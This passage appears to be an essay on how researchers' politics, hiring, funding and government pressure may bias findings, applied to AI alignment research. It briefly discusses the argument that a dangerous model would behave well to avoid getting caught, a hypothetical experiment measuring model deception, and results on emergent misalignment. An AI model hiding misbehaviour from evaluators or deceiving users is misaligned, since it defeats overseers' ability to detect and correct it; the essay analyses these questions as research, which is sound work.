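Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which supports their critique, explains that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. That adjustment compares teams only within the same category of disciplines, so a team that is alone in its category doesn't affect the estimate of ideology's effect.

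Four teams and their 80 data points dropped out in this way, and their results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Auspurg and Brüderl call this a coding error. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also object that Borjas and Breznau changed the outcome measure and the weighting used in the 2022 paper. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models, and in 81 of them they could not distinguish the effect of ideology from zero. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

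In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. In a preprint of the reply dated 23 June, they also suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may themselves be biased, because the two have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. This is weak evidence of bias, since people who check others' work tend to pick studies that already look doubtful.

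*The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks both papers by Borjas and Breznau for their standards of significance. Tables usually star results with P values below 0.05, but the original paper used 0.10 and the reply used 0.20. The blogger dislikes all such thresholds, but grants that even an estimate one standard error from zero is some evidence of an effect's direction "as long as no selection is going on", which is the point the two sides dispute.

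Borjas and Breznau also tried many models, and found a significant effect, at the 10% level, in 88% of the 883 they ran. Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant effect in 3 of 84. Both tallies can be accurate, because each side decided which models were reasonable enough to count. In a separate exchange with Auspurg about robustness checks, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) write in *Reply to Auspurg* that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested."

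The evidence for an ideological effect is therefore suggestive at best, because the unadjusted gap is small, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the result depends on how the analysis adjusts for discipline. Borjas and Breznau make that adjustment because training in a discipline may influence both a person's politics and their methods, and they call their analysis exploratory. However this dispute is settled, the teams' results varied widely, and that variation makes it possible for politics to influence findings.

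A commenter on the blog post raised a more basic problem. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it may reduce support for welfare programmes, whereas many left-leaning academics would dislike that effect. So a "pro-immigration" researcher might hope to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, or hope to find that it doesn't. The same problem arises in alignment research. Evidence that current models deceive people would please someone campaigning for a pause, but might also please a company that wants to look more careful than its rivals.

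### Economists' politics and their estimates

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, matched American economists to records of campaign contributions and to petitions with a left-wing or right-wing slant. The two sources agreed on the politics of 237 of the 238 economists who appeared in both. They trained a program to predict an economist's politics from phrases in their academic articles, adjusting for topic because a phrase common on the left in one field may have no political meaning in another. This let them estimate the politics of many economists who had neither donated nor signed a petition.

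Finally, they compared the predicted politics with 237 estimates of policy-relevant quantities, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment. Left-leaning authors tended to report estimates that supported government intervention, and right-leaning authors estimates that supported leaving markets alone.

Their example is the top rate of income tax. One standard formula sets the best rate at 1 / (1 + 1.5e), where e measures how strongly the taxable income of top earners responds to taxation. The best rate is 77% if e is 0.20 and 60% if e is 0.44. Moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors in this literature is associated with a change of about that size, so the formula could give quite different tax rates depending on whose estimate a government used.

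Jelveh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 262 estimates that have no obvious bearing on policy, such as the value of a recreational area, and found no link with politics. This weakens the argument that left-wing and right-wing economists use methods that give different numbers about everything. They also predicted each author's politics from only the earlier half of that author's papers, and the original link remained. Economists changing their politics in response to their findings therefore probably doesn't explain the link.

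The size of the link between economists' politics and their findings is less certain. Across 324 versions of the analysis, 93% pointed in the expected direction, but only 29% did so with statistical significance. Randomly reshuffled data almost never matched these results. None of the 46 estimates based only on economists whose politics had been observed directly was significant.

Jelveh and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, not a cause. They discuss one mechanism that involves no political motive. A researcher who knows that journals prefer significant results may choose the method most likely to produce one, given what they expect to find. If that expectation is reasonable, the situation is like that of the two researchers with prior odds of 1:9 and 9:1, except that their prior beliefs now influence the data as well as the conclusion. Other people will then mistake the two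 results for independent evidence.

Economists have also disagreed about whether they divide along political lines. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, recount that Gordon and Dahl found no divide between conservatives and liberals in 51 prominent economists' answers to policy questions. Van Gunten and colleagues analysed the same answers with a different model and found a consistent ideological dimension.

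### Names attached to claims

Javdani and Chang ran an experiment on 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Each participant said how far they agreed with 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists. Some saw a mainstream economist's name beside a statement, some saw the name of a less mainstream thinker, and others saw no name. For example, one statement came with the name of either Friedrich Hayek or Sigmund Freud. The experiment assigned the names at random, so differences in agreement must come from the names and not from who saw them.

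Replacing the mainstream name attached to a statement with a less mainstream one lowered participants' agreement with the statement by 7.3%, or 22% of a standard deviation. Removing the name lowered it by 11.3%, or 35% of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

Javdani and Chang attribute the results to both ideology and deference to authority. The second drop is hard to explain by ideology alone, because economists agreed less with a statement when it was anonymous than when it carried the name of a thinker outside the mainstream. If they mainly disliked such thinkers, they should have agreed more with the anonymous version. A well-known name of any kind therefore seems to have increased agreement. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group without names never saw a name on any statement and had read a notice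 asking them, in effect, to judge only the content.

Considering a speaker's name can also be reasonable. Javdani and Chang deliberately chose complex statements because they thought these would reveal ideology better, but the meaning of a complex statement can depend on who says it. The name is also evidence of how careful the speaker usually is. The result is still hard for most participants to justify, because they rejected this defence in a questionnaire at the end of the survey. Readers of alignment papers nearly always know whether the work comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or a group campaigning for a pause, and they may be no better at ignoring the source.

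### Political slant and failed replication

If politics often distorted research, one might expect politically convenient findings to fail when other scientists repeat the study. In *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, Reinero and colleagues (2020) tested this on 194 psychology articles that other teams had already tried to replicate. Those replications had more than 1.3 million participants. The study was an adversarial collaboration, designed jointly by people who disagree, and they fixed their analysis in advance.

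Doctoral students in psychology and a sample of US residents, drawn from across the political spectrum, read the abstracts and judged which side the findings favoured. In their Scientific American article *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, Reinero and Jay Van Bavel write that people might, for example, see a study that finds racial discrimination as consistent with a liberal outlook, and one that finds that prayer helps families stay united as consistent with a conservative one.

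Liberal findings were as likely to replicate as conservative ones, regardless of the coders' own politics. There was modest evidence that strongly slanted findings of either kind replicated less often. The Psychologist reports a difference of 34% using the students' ratings and 6% using the public's. These figures are too far apart to establish the size of the effect.

This is good evidence against the charge that liberal bias produces many false positives in psychology, but weaker evidence about whether researchers' politics affect their findings in general. First, Reinero and colleagues rated the slant of the findings, not the politics of the researchers, so a conservative finding by a liberal psychologist counts as conservative. Second, a replication repeats the original method, so it can help reveal a chance result but not a slanted design. If an anti-immigration team's combination of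 choices gives a negative effect, another team that makes the same choices with similar data may well get one too. Repeating the forced-choice questionnaires that find a left lean in chatbots would likewise not show whether their design is slanted.

Reinero and Van Bavel say peer review roots out groupthink because editors send papers to several anonymous experts with differing opinions. The Norwegian experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since independent reviewers can cancel out one another's biases only if those biases differ.

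### What is known about alignment researchers' politics

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers and members of the effective altruism movement in 2024. Its essay *Making a conservative case for alignment* reports that more than 98% of them identified as something other than conservative. The figure combines alignment researchers with effective altruists who work on other things. It also includes anyone who chose another label or none, so "other than conservative" does not necessarily mean left-wing. AE Studio had been pitching ideas about alignment to Republican lawmakers and wrote the essay to encourage more people to do so.

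The number is two years old, but if it is still roughly right, a random sample of 200 alignment researchers would include about four conservatives at most, too few to repeat the immigration study using party politics. Borjas and Breznau thought that nine teams were too few to reliably measure the effect of opposing immigration. Jelveh and colleagues chose to study economics partly to avoid this problem. They cite a study of Californian voter registrations that found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican among economists, compared with 44 among sociologists.

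A field in which nearly everyone shares a political outlook isn't necessarily biased, but comparing its researchers with one another can't reveal a bias they all have. In alignment, views on strategy are more promising to study, because people in the field disagree openly about whether to pause AI development, race to build more capable AI or work for AI companies.

### Updating on failures but not successes

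Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, described a possible leak of this kind in a talk in December 2025. He said that some of the many people alarmed by the strange behaviour of Sydney, an early Bing chatbot, "want to update hard on failures of alignment" but learn nothing from the ways in which alignment has turned out to be easy. He argued that if Sydney was evidence that alignment is hard, then later chatbots that didn't behave like Sydney are evidence against that.

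Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is very hard. They put the chance of an alarming incident this year at 60% if it is very hard and 30% if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, they should raise their 50% estimate to 67% if an incident happens and lower it to 36% if none does. They can't consistently raise it after an incident but leave it at 50% after a year without one.

But the two changes can differ greatly in size. If the chance of an incident is 10% under one view and 1% under the other, an incident should move a researcher's confidence in the first view from 50% to 91%, while a quiet year should lower it only to 48%. So a person who reacts strongly to failures and barely at all to successes may be reasoning well, as long as they expect failures to be rare.

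Pessimists also reply that a dangerous model would behave well to avoid getting caught. If so, good behaviour is about as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, which makes it weak evidence of safety. But each model behaves either well or badly, so if both kinds are equally likely to behave well, they are also equally likely to behave badly, and bad behaviour is no evidence of danger. Someone who uses this reply to set aside the successes has to set aside most of the failures too, unless failures are rare.

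Carlsmith didn't name or count anyone, so his remark is an observation rather than a measurement. He made it while criticising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts disaster, and he didn't discuss optimists who might make the opposite mistake. He said he was speaking only for himself and had written the essay the talk was based on before he joined Anthropic.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports what several researchers have concluded from recent progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Using the midpoint of each range, that change would require evidence about 12 times as likely if AI doesn't cause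 extinction as if it does. Readers who find the change too large can ask him which observations justify it.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks researchers can improve safeguards step by step, but says they are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he still predicts that much will break down with models far beyond human ability. These four largely agree that things have gone well so far. They disagree about the factor, which is how much evidence success with today's models provides about much stronger ones.

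That disagreement is hard to match to anyone's interests. Leike's employer would benefit commercially if people believed alignment was going well, but his own team matters more if hard problems remain. Garriga-Alonso's conclusion removed his reason for doing his job, so wishful thinking about his career is an unlikely explanation for it.

### Free choices in an alignment experiment

Researchers who run alignment experiments have at least as much freedom as the immigration teams did. Suppose they want to know whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. They have to choose:

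- **Prompts.** They could give the model ordinary requests from users, or scenarios that give it a strong reason to lie. The first choice shows how often it deceives people in normal use, and the second shows whether it can be pushed into deception at all.
- **A grader.** A person, a list of suspicious phrases or another AI model could decide which answers are deceptive. Somebody also has to write the grader's instructions, and these settle whether a misleading omission counts as a lie.
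- **A baseline.** They could compare the trained model with the original one, with a rival method, or with the original model after simply telling it to be honest.
- **A cut-off.** If the grader scores each answer from 0 to 10, they have to decide which scores count as deception.

Three sets of prompts, three graders, three baselines and two cut-offs give 54 possible analyses. Researchers also make smaller choices, such as how many answers to collect for each prompt and whether to count a refusal as honest.

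Suppose the researchers settle on 500 prompts and one grader. These are the shares of answers that count as deceptive:

| | Score of 8 or more | Score of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Original model, told to be honest | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Model trained with the new method | 2.0% | 11.4% |

A supporter of prosaic alignment could compare the first and last rows at the higher cut-off and accurately write that the method halves deception. A sceptic could compare the last two rows and write, just as accurately, that it achieves hardly more than a one-sentence instruction. The number of deceptive answers fell from 20 to 10, and an ordinary test gives a P value of about 0.06 for that drop, so a writer also has to choose whether to call it significant.

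If the two writers picked their comparisons for technical reasons, their political or strategic commitments didn't influence the choice. For example, the higher cut-off might be better because the grader is unreliable in the middle of its scale. Those commitments did influence the choice if a writer would have picked the other comparison had the numbers been reversed, but readers can't tell that from the published paper.

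None of the studies of economists, immigration researchers or psychologists compared alignment researchers' strategic views with their technical findings. The immigration experiment would be fairly easy to adapt to do this. Organisers could give many teams the same model and question, and ask each researcher beforehand whether they favour a pause, which result they expect and which they would prefer. Asking about preferences separately would account for people like the libertarian who wants an answer that their politics would not predict. The organisers would also need to record the analyses that teams tried and abandoned, which Borjas and Breznau lacked, and to recruit far more than nine teams with the less popular view.

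## How hiring, funding and governments select for views

An experiment that compares supporters and opponents of a pause can recruit only people who already work on alignment. It misses everyone who failed to get a job in the field, lost a grant or never applied. A field can lean one way even if each member weighs evidence perfectly, because other people influenced who joined.

Hiring and funding can produce a selection effect, a pattern in a group that comes from how its members got there. Suppose equally many able candidates hold two opposing technical views, A and B. Each has to get through four stages: a training programme, a first job, a grant and a permanent post. Everyone with view A gets through, but at each stage 20% of those remaining with view B drop out, because an interviewer finds them odd or because they feel unwelcome. After four stages, 41% of them are left, and 71% of the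 field holds view A. Nobody has changed their mind, yet an outsider who hears that 71% of experts believe A will take this as evidence for A.

Selection can also affect which questions researchers study. If they avoid questions that feel unsafe to ask, and honest answers to those questions would mostly support B, the published results will favour A even if every result is sound.

Some selection on views is proper. For example, an astronomy department that turns down astrologers treats their belief as evidence of poor judgement. But selection distorts a field's conclusions when it favours a view for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

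### The offer that Resolution withdrew

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent to work on alignment theory and experiments based on it. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus. At launch, Resolution listed agent foundations among the areas it was excited about.

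In 2026 it offered an agent foundations post to Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who has written a critical history of the field. He would have been a staff research scientist without a team to manage. Ngo had talked informally with Irving, Murfet and Hoogland, who all knew him. He signed the offer a few days later.

Soon afterwards Ngo wrote to Hoogland about a politics curriculum he ran. He suggested running it again before he joined, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. Hoogland noted that parts of it were controversial and arranged a meeting with Murfet. Ngo expected them to raise concerns and perhaps ask him to drop the course, but they told him they wanted to withdraw the offer. The disputed opinions, in the course and on Twitter, were about race, gender, immigration and national identity, and were mostly on the right.

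Ngo later learned in a long conversation with Irving that the curriculum had prompted the decision, but that Irving was more concerned about the tweets. By Ngo's account, Irving hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and worried that they might not join if they heard about Ngo's posts. Ngo didn't get the impression that any particular person had told Irving this. According to Ngo, Irving also said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

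Ngo gives Resolution credit for making the offer even though its leaders already had some sense that he was controversial. He doesn't think withdrawing an offer for political reasons is much worse than never making one for the same reasons. He had offered to keep Resolution's name out of his Twitter profile, and he regrets not mentioning the curriculum before he accepted.

Resolution's launch post and its later announcement of a large grant don't mention the case, so the details come from one party's report of private conversations. Irving, Murfet and Hoogland might describe those conversations differently.

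### Open inquiry and recruitment

Ngo objects on principle and on practical grounds. He regards free and open inquiry as an extremely important ethical commitment, above all for people who lead research organisations. He says that he won't be any less outspoken, but that decisions like this make it risky for younger and less wealthy researchers to pursue the truth wherever it leads. He also thinks that the most productive research environments have welcomed strange ideas, and that political evidence can improve theories of alignment.

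A commenter who is sometimes put off by Ngo's politics agreed with much of this. He argued that world-class intellectual work requires people to think outside the consensus, and that some of their thoughts will make colleagues uncomfortable. He added that an organisation whose culture can't cope with talking to people like Ngo is implicitly excluding roughly half of America.

The commenter TsviBT replied that talking to Ngo is different from hiring him. TsviBT wrote that even if Ngo contributed excellent ideas and treated everyone respectfully, other good people might have sound reasons to distrust his politics, and so be less likely to join or fund the organisation. The expected effect of hiring him could then be negative, and an employer who acted on that wouldn't necessarily be unprincipled. TsviBT argued that outsiders who hadn't talked to the potential recruits should be unsure, and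 didn't himself guess that all of this was true.

Other commenters doubted that Resolution was losing much. One guessed that it was excluding at most 10% of its potential hires, since people who work in AI are mostly left-wing and the rest tend to hide their views. But if that is right, Resolution loses few candidates because earlier selection has already removed or silenced most of the people it would exclude. Another commenter suggested that Irving was trying to widen the range of opinion by making Resolution more welcoming to academics from outside the field's usual social circle. This commenter thought that an organisation wanting more conservative thought would gain more from hiring religious conservatives or populists, whose ideas the community has heard less often.

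One commenter argued that an employer could sincerely trust a person less with alignment research because of their politics, since the work can require philosophical and sometimes moral judgement. This argument doesn't depend on recruits. Someone who disagrees with Ngo but finds his opinions milder than those of perhaps 35% of Americans replied that refusing to work with so many people has serious drawbacks. He added that an employer can learn little about someone's competence or integrity from their politics. Ngo doubted that most readers would accept this, because many people think their political opponents are incompetent and dishonest.

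The case for withdrawing the offer is strongest if hiring Ngo really would have kept many good researchers away. Resolution could have got a better idea of how many would stay away by asking some of the academics it hoped to hire. On the other side, Ngo argues that a right-wing employee would probably have improved Resolution's standing with the current US administration.

### One rule, two effects

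Some commenters didn't believe the stated reason. One argued that people usually exclude others because of their coalition, and that Resolution's leaders had discovered that Ngo was an outspoken member of the opposing one. On this view, talking about what future recruits might think lets people who value open inquiry exclude an opponent without admitting it, even to themselves. Another commenter found this implausible because people with that motive wouldn't have made the offer. The reply was that the leaders hadn't yet seen the curriculum when they made it.

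Both explanations fit everything Ngo describes. They differ on cases nobody has reported, such as how Resolution would treat an equally outspoken candidate on the left, or a candidate on the right whose opinions recruits would never hear.

Even if Irving's reported claim is correct and Resolution applies one rule to everybody, the rule could still favour one side. Suppose that 90 of 100 strong applicants lean left and 10 lean right, and that 20% of each group would refuse to work with an outspoken member of the other side. Hiring someone outspoken on the right would then put off 18 applicants, compared with two for someone outspoken on the left. An employer who rejects anybody likely to put off more than five applicants would reject the right-wing candidate and hire the left-wing one, without having any political preference. If most applicants leaned right, the same rule would favour the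 right.

The real numbers may be less lopsided, because extreme opinions also put off moderates on the same side. But AE Studio's survey suggests that applicants to alignment organisations are far from evenly divided, and a rule based on their comfort would tend to preserve that imbalance.

### What one withdrawn offer can show

If Ngo's account is accurate, a person can be denied a job in alignment research because of their political opinions, but the account doesn't show how often this happens. People who never get an interview seldom learn why, and Ngo thinks many other organisations would have ignored him or rejected him earlier. He could describe this case only because Resolution made him an offer and then told him its reasons.

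Resolution's choices matter more than those of a typical small employer because a candidate it rejects may have few similar places to apply. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it says it fills a gap because no large alignment organisation focuses on theory. Resolution planned to give its research directors substantial autonomy over hiring and team culture, which might allow one division to tolerate what another wouldn't. But the directors report to Irving, who supported the decision, according to Ngo.

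Nobody has identified a technical result that Resolution's staff got wrong, or failed to get, because Ngo wasn't there, so the case isn't evidence about technical findings. Political selection changes a field's average technical beliefs only if political and technical opinions are correlated. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are on the left and 20 on the right, and that 50% of the first group and 70% of the second believe some claim about alignment. Overall, 54% of candidates believe it, and if employers exclude everyone on the right, the figure falls to 50%. If the belief were equally common in both groups, excluding one group wouldn't change the figure.

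A shift of four points is small, but excluding people can do more serious harm that an average doesn't show. If only one or two people would have noticed a particular mistake, a field that excludes them may not correct it for years. This is a reason to worry about excluding unusual thinkers even when their politics have no bearing on their research.

### "Kolmogorov Complicity"

Taboos may do more damage than lost job offers if they spread. The blogger Scott Alexander described how in a 2017 essay, *Kolmogorov Complicity and the Parable of Lightning*. The title refers to Andrey Kolmogorov, a great Soviet mathematician who avoided conflict with the authorities and kept doing mathematics. Alexander imagines a government that insists lightning comes after thunder, and asks what would be lost if everyone had to profess such a seemingly unimportant falsehood.

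The claim does harm even though almost nothing depends on it. People see the flash before they hear the bang, so defenders of the official view have to explain that away, for instance by saying that moist air slows light down. That explanation is false, and anyone who studies light may now unwittingly contradict it and get into trouble. The authorities also can't admit that the rule is a formality. They have to present it as the result of honest inquiry, so the people most likely to challenge it are curious, truthful researchers who take them at their word. A country that punishes these researchers loses some of its best physicists over a question that none of them cared much about. Alexander sympathises with Kolmogorov's solution, which is to keep quiet in public and build trusted circles where people can talk freely.

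A taboo on one subject can therefore affect work on others in two ways. It can extend to claims connected to the forbidden one by evidence, or it can exclude people whose habits of mind were useful for everything else. The first matters for alignment only if the forbidden subjects bear on technical questions, as Ngo thinks they do, but the second can matter even if they don't.

There are some signs that people in the field hold back their views. One commenter's argument about the candidate pool assumed that right-wing people in AI hide their politics, and Ngo has admitted downvoting a post because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. The OpenAI example has nothing to do with party politics, which suggests that fear of a powerful employer can silence people just as fear of a political majority can.

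The evidence that a political taboo has reached technical questions is weak. Ngo published his complaint, and in the long public argument that followed, people defended both him and Resolution under their own names or established pseudonyms. Researchers have argued just as openly about whether prosaic alignment works and whether anyone should do it. Nobody in the argument over Resolution named an alignment hypothesis that people had stopped testing because of its political associations. But a successful taboo would also stop people from naming such a hypothesis, so their silence is only limited reassurance. A survey could test for a taboo by asking half of a group of researchers about a sensitive technical claim anonymously and the other half under their names. If the anonymous half were much more willing to endorse the claim, fear would be the likely reason.

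The Resolution case also differs from the parable in that, as Ngo reports it, Irving worried about who would join the organisation and did not ask anybody to affirm or deny a claim. A Resolution employee could believe everything in Ngo's curriculum and keep the job by not posting about it, which is close to Kolmogorov's own arrangement.

### Who pays for alignment research

A funder can influence a field by paying for one kind of work and not another, even if it never asks for a conclusion. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, will be the nonprofit's only funder at first. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on both success in hiring and the need for computing power.

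Almost a third of the money thus depends partly on recruitment. This condition is politically neutral, and a funder has good reason not to pay for staff who never arrive. But it also means that an organisation could lose funding, as well as recruits, if an employee discourages applicants. Ngo doesn't report that Coefficient Giving had any part in the decision about him.

Much of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, including digital minds and wild animal welfare. Moskovitz explained that grants used up the couple's attention and reputation as well as their money. Donors are entitled to make such choices, but when one donor funds most of an area, concern about that donor's reputation can end a line of research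 that nobody has shown to be mistaken. Applicants may then avoid any subject that seems likely to embarrass the donor, even if the donor wouldn't have minded.

More funders would weaken this effect as long as they didn't all share the same outlook. Resolution hopes to raise later funds from a mixture of sources, and expects that the OpenAI Foundation and people enriched by Anthropic's stock market listing may bring an enormous amount of new money into AI safety. That would end the dependence on one donor, but much of the new money would come from people whose wealth depends on AI companies. After selling some of his OpenAI shares, Ngo decided to hire research assistants with his own money, which few researchers can afford to do, partly so that no outside funder would have leverage over him.

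Selection by funders and selection by friends can reinforce each other. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes an overlapping community that draws on effective altruism and the study of existential risk. It maintains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A newcomer may get an introduction to the problem, a first grant and a first job from people who share the same views on which risks matter most. Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral convictions and claims to knowledge have become fused in this culture. Their account makes selection plausible, but we can't tell from a description of a community what its members would have concluded if they had entered the field another way.

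In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from more than 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, and removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field to 89.7%.

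According to Roytburg and Miller's tests, chance can't explain separation on this scale. Shared subject matter could explain much of it, because people usually write papers with others who study the same thing. The two communities are also less separate than the headline figure suggests, since 51% of the authors in the network were classed as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller didn't measure anyone's politics, so their findings bear only indirectly on political selection. A safety researcher who makes an assumption that an ethics researcher would question may not have a co-author who questions it. Even fewer safety researchers would have such a co-author if a few well-connected people left.

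### Pressure from governments

A government can select for views by deciding which research it supports and which products it buys. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new instructions to scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. The agency had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias" in models.

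President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The administration presented the policy as removing a political slant that developers had built into their models. Critics worried that it would substitute another slant, or discourage researchers from studying whether models discriminate against some users.

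Both measures mainly influence which questions researchers study. A left lean in chatbots is a real subject of research, and a scientist can study ideological bias well or badly whichever government asks for the work. An earlier administration also chose a question when it asked partners to work on fairness. Findings are at risk once a partner expects to lose access, contracts or funding for reporting an unwelcome answer. The order covers government purchases, not research, but a company that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to prefer tests in which its model appears neutral. Tam's and Hagendorff's disagreement about questionnaires suggests that such a company could find a defensible test that gives the result it needs.

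We do not know how much these instructions have changed what alignment researchers publish. One could look for an effect by comparing the publications of institutions that depend on US federal agreements with those of similar institutions abroad, before and after March 2025. A change in their findings on the same topics would be much more troubling than a change in topics, which would be unsurprising.

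### Election spending

In 2026 alignment researchers and their employers also became visibly involved in American elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October on candidates of both parties who favoured regulation. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems.

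Much of the money passed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs. Of this, $44.4 million came from committees that Gage describes as concerned with safety or with corporate control of AI, and $27.9 million from committees that favour lighter regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports over $180 million, but this is what AI developers and key individuals gave to political groups, including groups that needn't disclose their donors. The figures don't contradict each other, because groups can receive money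 without spending it on candidates.

The two largest networks are tied to rival companies. According to Stan, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. At the end of June, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its initial $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By November, Gage put the company's contribution at $40 million. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reports that Dario Amodei gave a further $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation.

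These sums could put pressure on research. Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic finds that a danger Public First's candidates have warned about is smaller than people thought. Her employer has spent $40 million supporting such candidates, so she may expect the result to be unwelcome. But the company also sells AI models and would benefit from evidence that they are safe. An outsider can't tell which interest would matter more to her managers, and she may not know either.

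Researchers can also put pressure on their employers. Curi writes that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, in part because of an internal revolt at OpenAI. So we can't infer researchers' views from their company's political spending, and a reader who dismisses OpenAI's safety papers because of Brockman's donations may be dismissing the work of people who objected to those donations.

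Unlike a researcher's private opinions, their larger political donations are public in federal records. This helps people study bias. Jelveh and colleagues used such records to identify economists' politics, and someone could now try the same with alignment researchers. But prospective employers and government officials can also look up these records. Curi reports that allies of Trump have opened a campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism. A researcher who hopes to work with a federal agency might reasonably hesitate to donate to Trump's opponents, or to join a company that does.

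The spending may also change who feels the field is for them. Public First supported candidates of both parties, and donors told Curi that party wasn't their main motive. According to Gage, however, the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. She cautions that the influence of money is hard to separate from the national swing, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

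Even so, the network's successful candidates are now mostly from one party. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, is more partisan. Its director told Curi that Republican leaders and the administration oppose most Americans on AI and that Democrats should boldly take up the issue. If the public comes to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, fewer conservative students may apply to work on alignment, and the field could become more one-sided even if no employer turned anyone away.

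## Ways to keep a study's result independent of its authors' views

Researchers in a field that leans one way can't count on their biases cancelling out, and recruiting people with other views may take years. In the meantime, they can run their studies in ways that give them fewer chances to steer towards the answer they want. Most of these methods come from psychology, medicine and physics, and alignment researchers have started to borrow some of them.

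### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypothesis, how they will collect the data, which data they will exclude and which statistical test they will use. They post this plan on a public website that records the date before collecting the data. They then report the planned analysis whatever it shows, and label any other analysis as exploratory. For a registered report, a journal also has reviewers assess the plan and decides, before anyone knows the result, whether to publish the study.

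Preregistration removes much of the analytic flexibility that the immigration teams had. With a registered report, the journal also commits to publishing the result even if it is unwelcome. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The gap is so large that selective reporting probably explains much of it, though researchers may also save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports.

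Researchers don't always follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* checked some of the earliest preregistered studies and found seven that had used a different statistical model from the planned one, only four of which disclosed the change. Changing a plan can be an improvement, though, because sticking to a faulty one can make a study's conclusions invalid, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* points out. The paper adds that preregistration doesn't guarantee sound statistics.

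Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Several papers from 2026 did use it, with mixed results. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) discloses that the data did not support its first registered hypothesis and that its second was uninformative. Without a public plan, the researchers could have left out both hypotheses without anyone knowing.

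*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions, compared with 20% on the questions the original researchers had featured. The effect was real, but the original choice of questions had made it look about three times as common.

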